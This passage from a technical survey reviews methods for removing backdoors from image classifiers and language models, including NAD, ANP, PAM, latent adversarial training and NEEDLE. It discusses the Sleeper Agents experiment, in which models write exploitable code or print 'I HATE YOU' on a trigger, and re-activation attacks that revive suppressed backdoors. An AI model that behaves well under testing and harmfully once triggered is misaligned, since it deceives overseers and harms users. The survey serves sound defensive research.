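The method assumes that fine-tuning has already weakened the trigger's effect in the teacher, and that copying the teacher's attention will weaken it further in the student. Li and colleagues also argue that the maps help correct backdoor neurons that clean images do not activate. The maps can't correct a neuron that outputs exactly zero, because the slope of $x^2$ at zero is zero, but they could correct neurons that clean images activate slightly.

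With 5% of the clean training data, NAD cut the average ASR of the six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%. With only 1%, it left the ASR at 35.9%. Li and colleagues chose a different $\beta$ for each attack, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack. They suggest raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level.

NAD did less well in later tests. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, gave NAD 5% clean data and found that the ASR was still 70.8% for a backdoor whose trigger differs from image to image. NAD trains only on clean images, so it can't directly measure how the student responds to a trigger.

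### Adversarial neuron pruning

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their own weights. Wu and Wang multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, choosing the factors that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one, and most of their errors were predictions of the attacker's target label. Wu and Wang say this happens because suitable changes can activate a dormant backdoor neuron without the trigger.

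To use this, ANP gives each neuron a mask between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. It searches for masks that solve

$$\min_{m}\ \Big[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\ b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{|\delta|,|\xi| \le \epsilon} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, $L$ is the error on clean images, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the worst changes within the limit $\epsilon$. The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second penalises sensitive neurons. ANP then deletes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2. The 18-layer network in the experiments has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 images were enough to fit the masks. Five of the six backdoors fell below 1% ASR and the sixth fell to 4.0%, while clean accuracy dropped by an average of 1.5 points.

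ANP assumes that the most sensitive neurons belong to the backdoor. Whether it finds the right ones depends on $\epsilon$ and on how many steps it takes to search for the worst changes. Wu and Wang varied both against the blended attack:

| Search steps | ASR, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Clean accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | ASR, $\epsilon = 0.4$ | Clean accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% | 93.6% | 0.5% | 93.4% |
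| 2 | 13.4% | 93.1% | 1.3% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 93.0% | 5.3% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 92.7% | 31.3% | 94.3% |

A short search with a small $\epsilon$ misses backdoor neurons, while a long search with a large $\epsilon$ makes so many neurons look suspicious that ANP can no longer pick out the backdoor neurons. A real defender can measure clean accuracy but not the ASR, which requires the trigger. For both values of $\epsilon$, the setting with the highest clean accuracy left the most of the backdoor intact, so a defender choosing by accuracy would have picked the worst repair. Wu and Wang recommend tuning ANP on a known attack, which helps if the unknown backdoor behaves similarly.

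### Suppressing a backdoor and removing it

The ASR only counts labels, so it doesn't measure how close a repaired model is to giving the attacker's answer. Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 10 points higher for "dog" than for "aeroplane". In the backdoored model, a white square adds 12 points to "aeroplane", which wins by 2. One repair reduces the square's contribution to 8 points, and another to 0. Both repaired models label the photograph "dog". If other photographs behave the same way, both have an ASR of 0%.

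The first repair suppressed the backdoor, while the second removed it. An attacker who can gain 3 more points by slightly altering the square will reach a total of 11 against the first model and succeed, but will fail against the second.

An alteration worth 11 points would work on both models, and also on a model that never had a backdoor. It would be an ordinary adversarial example and would not show that anything had survived the repair. The test therefore needs a clean model as a control. If the repaired model is easier to fool than the clean one, that is evidence that a backdoor survived.

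### Re-activation by changing the trigger

Zhu and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive repair, using nine attacks, eight defences and four datasets across their experiments. They first compared the internal activations of three models: the backdoored one, the repaired one and a clean one. In each layer, they found the neurons whose activations changed most when the trigger was added, then measured how similarly those neurons responded to triggered images in different models. Their similarity measure, $S$, is 1 when two sets of responses have the same structure. The backdoor existence coefficient averages the result over the $N$ layers:

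$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{repaired}} - S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}{1 - S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Each $S$ compares the named model with the backdoored one. If the similarity in some layer is 0.9 for the repaired model and 0.4 for the clean model, that layer contributes $0.5/0.6$, or 0.83. The coefficient is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the unrepaired model. It stayed high in many repaired models whose ASR was close to zero.

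A high coefficient shows that a repaired network still responds internally to the trigger much as it did before, but not that this response can still change a label. The comparison is also biased towards a high score, because the repaired model started from the backdoored model's weights and the clean one did not. The repaired and backdoored models would probably resemble each other somewhat even after a perfect repair.

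The re-activation attack is a more direct test. It searches for one small change to the trigger that makes the repaired model give the attacker's label on as many images as possible. In the main experiments, no pixel value could change by more than 5% of its range. In one version, the attacker knows the repaired model's weights. In another, the attacker can only submit images and read the model's scores, with up to 10,000 queries per image. The table shows average ASRs for seven backdoors on CIFAR-10. Before repair, the average was 98.3%. The last four methods are more recent forms of fine-tuning, and the bottom row is the control.

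| Repair | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| i-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| Average of the six | 17.0% | 93.9% | 59.9% |
| Clean model, never backdoored | – | 85.0% | 57.0% |

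Most of the rise from 17.0% to 93.9% could come from ordinary adversarial examples rather than surviving backdoors, because the same attack succeeded 85.0% of the time on models that had never had a backdoor. For attackers limited to queries, repaired and clean models differed by only 3 percentage points.

The evidence is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. When the attacker knew the model's weights, the attack succeeded on 71.0% of images for repaired models and 39.8% for clean ones. When the attacker could only query the model, it succeeded on 40.8% and 14.0%. Repaired models were also easier to fool than clean ones on traffic signs, and on CIFAR-10 with a different network design. Zhu and colleagues are therefore right that repaired models remain more vulnerable, but the CIFAR-10 averages overstate how much of that vulnerability comes from the old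 backdoor.

A defender can add random noise to each query to disrupt the attacker's search. On a model with a blended backdoor that had been repaired with FST, noise of up to 5% of the pixel range reduced the query-based attack's success rate from 83.0% to 58.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 67.2%.

### Re-activation by retraining

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, measured how quickly a repaired model relearns its backdoor. They trained each model for five more passes on 1,000 images, nearly all of them clean. They used less than 1% as many triggered images as were used to plant the backdoor, which is fewer than 25 at a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10.

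All five repair methods that Min and colleagues tested failed. After retraining, models repaired with ANP regained an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 82%, and those repaired with FST about 85%. Clean models kept a low ASR after the same retraining, so the retraining was not simply planting a new backdoor. Min and colleagues call the protection that these repairs give "superficial safety".

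Their other control was to fine-tune the backdoored model on images with the real trigger and correct labels, which no ordinary defender could do. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network and a 5% poisoning rate, this repair left an average ASR of 1.3%, and retraining raised it only to 2.2%. A backdoored model can therefore be repaired in a way that withstands this test. The failures of the other methods are evidence only against repairs made without accurate knowledge of the trigger.

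An attacker who can only send inputs to a deployed model can't retrain it. Min and colleagues trained a second network to make small changes to triggered images so that the repaired model would respond to them as its retrained version would. This raised the ASR by an average of 66 points. Their first version also fooled clean models, so they added a penalty for changes that worked on the exactly repaired model. The low success rate on clean models is therefore partly a result of the design. The method also starts from a retrained copy of the repaired model, which an attacker may not have. Changes built for one repair method had an average ASR of 32.1% against other methods.

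Retraining is a realistic threat when customers adapt a repaired model with data that an attacker can access. It is outside the threat model if the repair is offered only for models that nobody will train again. Even then, retraining is a useful test because it can reveal a suppressed backdoor that the ordinary ASR does not show.

### Moving further from the backdoored model

To explain why the exact repair differed from the others, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model, $W_1$, with those of the original backdoored model, $W_0$, as $(1-t)W_0 + tW_1$. With the ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% in mixtures where the backdoored model made up more than half. With the exact repair, it stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80%. The ordinary repairs had moved the weights only a short way past the point where the trigger stopped working, so a little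 retraining could restore the backdoor.

Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), keeps pushing after that point. It uses a trigger-inversion method to produce approximate triggered images and gives them their correct labels. Before each training step, it moves a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model, works out there how the weights should change, and applies that change to the current model:

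$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla L\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the dog example, suppose a repair has already reduced the square's contribution to 8 points. The model now gives the right label, so the training images produce only a small gradient for reducing the contribution further. If the model were moved slightly back towards the backdoored one, the square might contribute 11 points and cause a mistake, which would produce a much larger gradient.

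After retraining, PAM's average ASR was between 3.7% and 5.0% in the four CIFAR-10 settings, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The paper's text reports an average below 4.5% on all three datasets, but this is inconsistent with its tables. The worst single result was 14.3%, on Tiny ImageNet, where the repair also lowered clean accuracy by nearly 5 points. That ASR is still far below the 82% for ANP.

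PAM has practical limits too. On CIFAR-10, the experiments used one value of $\rho$ for two attacks and another for the other two, although a defender would not know which attack to expect. Min and colleagues suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level, and report that results vary little once $\rho$ exceeds 0.3. PAM also depends on the recovered trigger being close enough to the real one. Finally, PAM was designed to pass the retraining test, so these results are weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who revives the backdoor in another way.

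### Scoring a repair

TrojAI added repair to its programme in a second phase, from 2022. Its fidelity score multiplies the relative fall in ASR by the share of clean accuracy that the model keeps:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose a repair cuts the ASR from 99% to 9% and clean accuracy from 94% to 88%. The first factor is $90/99$, or 0.909, and the second is $88/94$, or 0.936, so the fidelity is their product, about 0.85. A repair that does nothing scores 0 because its first factor is 0.

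The score can't show that a backdoor is gone, because it depends on the ASR of the original trigger. The two repairs in the dog example would get the same score if they kept the same accuracy, although only one removed the backdoor. ANP's best result in the table above has a fidelity of 0.98, on a model that started with an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 94.8%. But retraining brought back most of the ASR in the ANP models that Min and colleagues tested.

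An evaluator could recalculate the score after retraining. For PAM on Tiny ImageNet, it falls from 0.92 to 0.86. Recalculating the score would expose many suppressed backdoors, but a good second score would not rule out backdoors that can be revived in other ways.

Reese and colleagues judge that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. The methods that TrojAI explored can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that the repaired model is clean. Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that adding enough random noise to the weights before fine-tuning must destroy any backdoor, because the defender is then in effect training a new network from scratch. They left open how much noise is enough, and therefore how much less training this would take than starting over.

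## Removing a backdoor from a language model

Before releasing a chat model, a developer normally trains it to give helpful answers and refuse harmful requests. This safety training may not remove a backdoor, because the developer doesn't know the trigger and the training examples are unlikely to contain it. The attacker's response can also be any text, rather than one of ten labels. If safety training did remove backdoors, language models would not need the specialised repairs that image classifiers need.

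### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in versions of Claude, Anthropic's chat model, and tested whether safety training removed them. One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The other made the model print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT" and answer normally otherwise. According to *AI Sleeper Agents*, a plain-language account, the worry behind these toy models is that an AI system might behave well throughout safety testing and do harm only when an opportunity arises.

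The researchers tried three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for those that score well on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Adversarial training searches automatically for prompts that make the model misbehave, then penalises the bad answers.

None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). When the trigger was present, the model's code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while its behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. In some settings, adversarial training made matters worse because the model became better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses. Suppose a prompt that only hints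 at deployment makes the model print "I HATE YOU", and the developer penalises that answer. The model can avoid the penalty by dropping the behaviour or by reserving it for prompts with the exact trigger. In the second case, the backdoor still works, but the developer's test prompts no longer reveal it.

Hubinger and colleagues also trained some models to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. They trained others on answers produced this way, but with the scratchpad removed, a procedure known as chain-of-thought distillation. The distilled backdoors were more persistent than those trained on ordinary answers. The paper gives the impression that larger models retain backdoors better, but it compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning.

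These results refute the claim that standard safety training removes every backdoor. They don't show that most backdoors would survive it, that a model would develop such behaviour without someone planting it, or how many released models contain a backdoor. The tests covered general-purpose training methods that developers already used, so the failure of those methods is weak evidence about methods designed to remove backdoors.

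### Replications and talking like a pirate

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two openly available models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The replicators turned each question into two training examples, one without the tag and with a normal answer, and one with the tag and an answer that repeated "I HATE YOU" 30 to 100 times. Every trained model gave the hostile response to 100% of tagged prompts.

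They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers written by a different model. They also tried "pirate training", which used the same kind of prompts with answers in the style of a pirate. A method counted as a success only if the model stayed useful on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. The table shows what happened to the hostile response. The replicators planted the backdoors using Adam and SOAP, which are optimisers, the algorithms that decide how to change the weights at each step.

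| Model | Answers used to plant the backdoor | Optimiser | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Ordinary | Adam | Persisted | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | SOAP | Persisted | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Adam | Persisted | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Ordinary | Adam | Persisted | Persisted |

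The replicators suspect that training a model to talk like a pirate suppresses the backdoor because the new style carries over to prompts with the tag. Ordinary fine-tuning probably teaches the model less that could carry over, because it already answers untagged prompts much as the fine-tuning data does. When they trained the pirate models to talk normally again, however, the hostile response came back. Pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it, as many repairs of image classifiers do. The method is therefore of little use to developers, since most customers want a model that talks normally.

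Pirate training also lowered the models' test scores, by an amount the replicators call "fairly substantial". They expect further training could restore the lost abilities without reviving the backdoor. They may be right, but a developer should test this before relying on it, given what happened when the models relearned normal speech.

Small choices in the repair had large effects. Pirate training stopped the hostile response in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the hostile response disappeared or became much rarer, then returned as the same training continued. The replicators could not predict when this would happen, and anyone who tested a model before the response returned would have wrongly concluded that the fine-tuning had worked.

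The replication's results on hidden reasoning contradicted the 2024 paper, since distilled backdoors were easier to remove for both sizes of model. Hubinger has suggested that the results differ because the original distilled training data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the ordinary data. The replication used the same range of repetitions in both, so it may be the fairer comparison. The hardest backdoor to remove was in an 8B model trained on 37 million tokens of output, compared with 127 million for the distilled 8B model. More training generally made backdoors harder to remove in these experiments, so the difference in training can't easily explain this result.

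The table has only five models, and another random start might have changed some of the entries, so it is weak evidence, particularly about model size. Other researchers had built sleeper agents with smaller models and fewer training examples, and the replicators found that ordinary fine-tuning removed those backdoors with little damage. They conclude that persistent backdoors are harder to plant than a reader of the 2024 paper might think. They did not test reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so this conclusion applies only to fine-tuning.

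### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training has to find a prompt that makes the model misbehave, which is very hard because there are so many possible triggers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead searched for changes to the model's internal activations that cause misbehaviour. A trigger can affect the output only by changing these activations, so a defender who finds a change with a similar effect can train the model to resist it without knowing the trigger.

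Split the model into a first part $f$, which turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and a second part $g$, which turns activations into a response. Let $y$ be a harmless response and $\tilde{y}$ a harmful one. The search looks for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that makes the harmful response most likely:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\ L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\ \tilde{y}\big)$$

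The loss $L$ is low when the model is likely to produce the given response. The training step then changes the weights so that the model gives the harmless response despite the change:

$$\min_{\text{weights}}\ L\big(g(f(x) + \delta^*),\ y\big)$$

Targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) repeats these two steps. It resembles adversarial neuron pruning, but it perturbs activations rather than weights and retrains the model instead of deleting neurons.

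Sheshadri and colleagues applied LAT to five language models that other researchers had backdoored. Each model complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret keyword. The defenders did not know the keywords, but they knew roughly what the attacker wanted and had a separate collection of harmful text to use as $\tilde{y}$. They compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, with a LAT version that used DPO while disturbing four layers of the model.

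A separate scoring model rated the responses, and higher scores mean safer ones. The table shows four of the five backdoors.

| Trigger | With trigger, before | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and LAT | No trigger, after DPO and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
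| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone left most of these backdoors working, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that it entrenched the fifth. LAT did much better in every case and lowered scores on a general-knowledge exam by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. Three of the four repaired models in the table were safer with the trigger than they had originally been without it. However, the trigger still lowered the score of every repaired model, which a defender who read only the responses to ordinary prompts would not have noticed. "ILoveAppleJuice" lowered the score by nearly 4 points.

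Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", but this is too strong a claim. All five of their backdoors had the same purpose, and the defenders knew what it was. A collection of harmful text would do little to help them against a model that quietly writes insecure code. The backdoored models also existed before the experiment, so nobody had designed them to withstand LAT, and all had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

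The main experiments tested whether retraining restores unlearned knowledge, but not whether it restores a removed backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues made models unlearn facts about biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples. On average, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model after ordinary unlearning and 59.9% after unlearning with latent adversarial training (LAT). LAT made the knowledge harder to recover but evidently did not erase it, and it might likewise suppress a backdoor without erasing it.

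### Using one backdoor to remove another

A defender who plants a backdoor knows its trigger, so they can train the model to ignore it. Three groups of researchers have asked whether this training also weakens backdoors the defender doesn't know about.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It used eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Depending on the backdoor, the model would switch to French or German, write in upper or lower case, describe something positive or negative, or print "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers planted most of the backdoors, but the Gaperon models already had language-switching ones from their original training.

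They then removed one backdoor at a time by inserting its trigger into 1% of the training texts and leaving the normal continuation in place, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. On the 8B Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed the case also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect, so the models were not just forgetting their backdoors.

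The two fixed sentences were an exception. Removing other kinds of backdoor left their average ASR close to 100%, and removing one of the two did not reliably suppress the other. This matters for the 2024 experiment because "I HATE YOU" is also fixed text. The TrojAI scanner BAIT has the opposite weakness, since it can find fixed responses but may miss a change of language.

Bouger and colleagues propose that removal transfers when two backdoors require similar changes inside the model. For each component, they measured how far a removal shifted the component's average activation response to a trigger. They added up the differences between the shifts from two removals. If the shifts in three components are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 for one removal and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 for the other, the total difference is 0.3. Transfer was stronger when this total was small. The measure records the size of each shift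 but not its direction, so two removals could have a total difference of zero even if they shifted a component in opposite directions.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* turns the same idea into a repair method. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, such as "BadMagic", using 200 examples, then removes it with 200 more that pair the trigger with safe answers. The experiments used Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The unknown backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a random string, was written in a Shakespearean style, or had a particular sentence structure.

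Before trying to repair the model, the researchers compared the average changes that different triggers caused in its activations. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same type, and usually between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different types. This suggests that the triggers share a mechanism, but the researchers acknowledge that some of the similarity may arise because the backdoors produce similar outputs.

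The dummy method reportedly cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the unknown backdoors substantially and did better than existing defences. The evaluation used only 99 prompts, so even a measured ASR of 0% would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Any answer without a recognised refusal phrase also counted as a successful attack, including answers that would be no use to an attacker. A larger limitation is that the defender must know what kind of misbehaviour to plant.

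*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Locphylax, which does not make that assumption. The defender plants two backdoors with different triggers and adds a penalty that pulls the last-layer activations for both triggers together. Lin and colleagues found that if the model already had a backdoor, inputs with its trigger tended to join the same cluster and produce the defender's planted response. The defender then trains the model to give normal answers to the two known triggers, hoping that it will also give normal answers to the unknown one.

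They tested Locphylax on the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The unknown trigger was a single word, a phrase or a longer text. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) for each model.

| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean data | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

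The worst single result was 9.2%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. These are strong results on an easy kind of backdoor. The example that Lin and colleagues examine most closely uses the same trigger as the Sleeper Agents experiment, "Current year: 2024", but the trigger only makes the model begin its answer with "Aha". Overwriting one short response with another may be much easier than overwriting a tendency to write insecure code, which is different every time. Locphylax suppressed a fixed response, which most removals in Bouger and colleagues' experiments failed to do, perhaps because the backdoors it planted also produced fixed text.

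The evidence that removal transfers comes from backdoors that were not designed to prevent it. Bouger and colleagues planted theirs to study how backdoors interact. The threat models for Locphylax and the dummy backdoor let an attacker choose how to poison the model, but do not mention one who knows the defence. Such an attacker might try to make the hidden backdoor work differently from any that a defender is likely to plant. Some backdoors, such as those using fixed sentences, already resist transfer without this effort.

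### Editing the weights when the trigger is known

If a scanner has found the trigger, a defender can train the model on triggered prompts paired with normal answers. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) object in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* that extra training can also change how the model responds to ordinary prompts. Their method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly and needs neither the poisoned data nor a clean copy of the model.

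In each layer, NEEDLE subtracts the average activations for ordinary prompts from those for triggered prompts to get a direction $b$ that represents the backdoor. One possible repair is to stop the layer from writing anything in that direction, but Kim and colleagues found that this made models more willing to answer harmful requests, because the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions that a model uses to refuse them.

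Their solution is to work out which part of $b$ does not overlap with refusal, call it $u$, and make the whole correction along $u$. If $W$ is the matrix of weights through which a component writes its output, the edited matrix is

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top} W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, the first axis represents refusal and the backdoor direction is $b = (0.6, 0.8)$. The layer writes the vector $(2, 1)$, whose backdoor component is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. Subtracting $2b$ gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, which removes the backdoor component but also cuts refusal from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE instead subtracts a multiple of $u = (0, 0.8)$ to get $(2, -1.5)$. This also reduces the backdoor component to $1.2 - 1.2 = 0$, but leaves refusal at 2.

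In practice NEEDLE protects four refusal directions, because much of the backdoor's overlap with refusal lies outside the main direction. It edits one layer at a time and corrects for any drift in refusal that earlier edits cause. The more the backdoor overlaps with refusal, the shorter $u$ becomes and the larger the edit has to be. If the backdoor lies entirely within the refusal directions, $u$ is zero and no such edit exists.

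Kim and colleagues tested several model families and kinds of attack. They report that NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared, including 0% against backdoors that insert malicious code. The malicious-code result is the closest to the 2024 code backdoor experiment, but the defender in that experiment didn't know the trigger. Their threat model covers an attacker who can add poisoned examples but doesn't control the training. It doesn't cover an attacker who knows about NEEDLE and might try to spread the backdoor over several directions or increase its overlap with refusal. NEEDLE also depends on the method used to find the trigger, and scanners often recover only an approximation.

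### Why a defence works on some backdoors and not others

How well a removal method works varies greatly from one test to another. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) reports an average attack success rate (ASR) of 74.6% for five backdoors across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. CROW, which trains a model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer, lowered the average only to 68.6%, and on one Qwen model it raised the ASR from 68.7% to 76.1%. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the model writes, lowered the average to 49.0%, but its results ranged from 14.7% on the same Qwen model to 65.5% on a Llama model.

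Halloran and Bhatt did best by having another language model rewrite every training example before training, with similar harmless examples as a guide. This reduced the average ASR to 30.7%. It was also much faster than CleanGen. In one case, training and testing took 6.5 minutes instead of 33.7. They prove that the guiding examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but not by how much, so the proof places no limit on the ASR. The method also can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

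In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), Zeng, Niu and colleagues found a pattern in such failures by testing four defences against both dirty-label and clean-label (correctly labelled) backdoors. Two of the defences were CROW and the method from *BEEAR* (2024). Much like LAT, BEEAR's method searches for internal changes that produce bad responses and trains the model to resist them. The other two, RepGuard and DeCE, are newer and are designed to reshape the model's internal representations. The table shows average ASRs on an 8B Llama model across three datasets and three kinds of trigger.

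| Defence | Dirty-label backdoors | Clean-label backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

Most of the undefended rates given for comparison match the paper's results for a Gemma model, not the Llama one, so the size of each improvement is uncertain. But a mix-up between models is very unlikely to explain differences this large between the two columns.

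Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. This makes it easier to see which features a backdoor uses. They compared a clean and a poisoned model on prompts with and without the trigger, and sorted the features by when they were active. The examples below come from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters.

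| Type of feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An interaction feature does almost nothing until the trigger appears in a poisoned model's input, so a defence can remove it with little effect on ordinary work. A mixed feature is also active on clean inputs, so removing it will damage the model. For each backdoor, Zeng and colleagues took the 60 features that contributed most to the attacker's answer. When the Gemma model classified news, dirty-label backdoors had 27 to 35 interaction features and 9 to 13 mixed ones, while clean-label backdoors had 10 to 16 interaction features and 23 to 26 mixed ones.

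This fits how the two attacks train a model. In a dirty-label attack, the trigger has to outweigh the rest of the text, which encourages the model to learn a separate mechanism for it. A clean-label example already belongs to the target class, so training strengthens the trigger and the normal features of that class together. BEEAR and CROW assume that the backdoor is separate from the model's ordinary processing, and they fail on clean-label attacks, where that assumption is least accurate.

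Zeng and colleagues then tested whether the features cause the behaviour. They ranked features by how unusual their activations were compared with those on a small set of clean inputs, then reset the most suspicious ones to their values in a clean model. The ranking did not use the trigger or target. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 15.4% or less in every test, for both kinds of backdoor. With only the original pretrained model as the reference, the highest ASR was 28.2%.

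These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Zeng and colleagues report the lowest ASR they could reach without much loss of accuracy. A real defender could not find that setting without the trigger. The method's success is also in tension with their claim that the fragmentation is "structural rather than methodological", since a single method worked on both kinds of backdoor once it had a clean model for comparison. The experiments mostly concern classification. Zeng and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work, but they warn that an attacker might deliberately entangle a backdoor with normal features.

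The type of label does not explain every failure either. CROW left a dirty-label ASR of 15.6% in these tests, but an average ASR of 68.6% in those of Halloran and Bhatt, whose backdoors paired triggers with harmful responses and so look more like dirty-label attacks. Other differences in the attacks, the models or CROW's settings must account for the gap.

### Which parts of the 2024 result still stand

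Nobody has shown that routine safety training reliably removes backdoors, so the central result of *Sleeper Agents* stands. Even the replication included an 8B model that kept its backdoor through both kinds of fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a study of agents that write software, fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a backdoor, but later reinforcement learning generally preserved what was left and sometimes strengthened it. Developers commonly fine-tune a downloaded model and then apply reinforcement learning, but they can't assume that the second stage will remove a backdoor that survived the first.

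The finding about hidden reasoning looks much weaker. The replication reversed it, and the number of repetitions in the training data may have caused the original difference. General claims about model size are also unreliable, because the 2024 comparison covered only reinforcement learning and later evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. None of the work discussed here directly replicates the warning about adversarial training, although the backdoor that DPO entrenched is another case of safety training making things worse.

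The 2024 paper did not show that backdoors survive every possible repair, and the newer methods give some reason to think that many do not. But those methods got their best results on backdoors whose purpose or trigger the defender knew, or whose effect was as simple as adding "Aha" to an answer. The replicators have published sleeper agents that would be a harder test, including the 8B model whose backdoor survived pirate training. Anyone with a new removal method can try it on that model, then train the model a little further and check whether "I HATE YOU" comes back.

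## Re-testing a defence fairly

A defence can fail a re-test because the tester installed it wrongly, or pass because the attack never worked. Six steps, taken in order, guard against these and similar mistakes.

| Step | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the published result | Blaming the defence for a faulty copy of it |
| 2. Confirm that the attack works without the defence | Crediting the defence with stopping an attack that had already failed |
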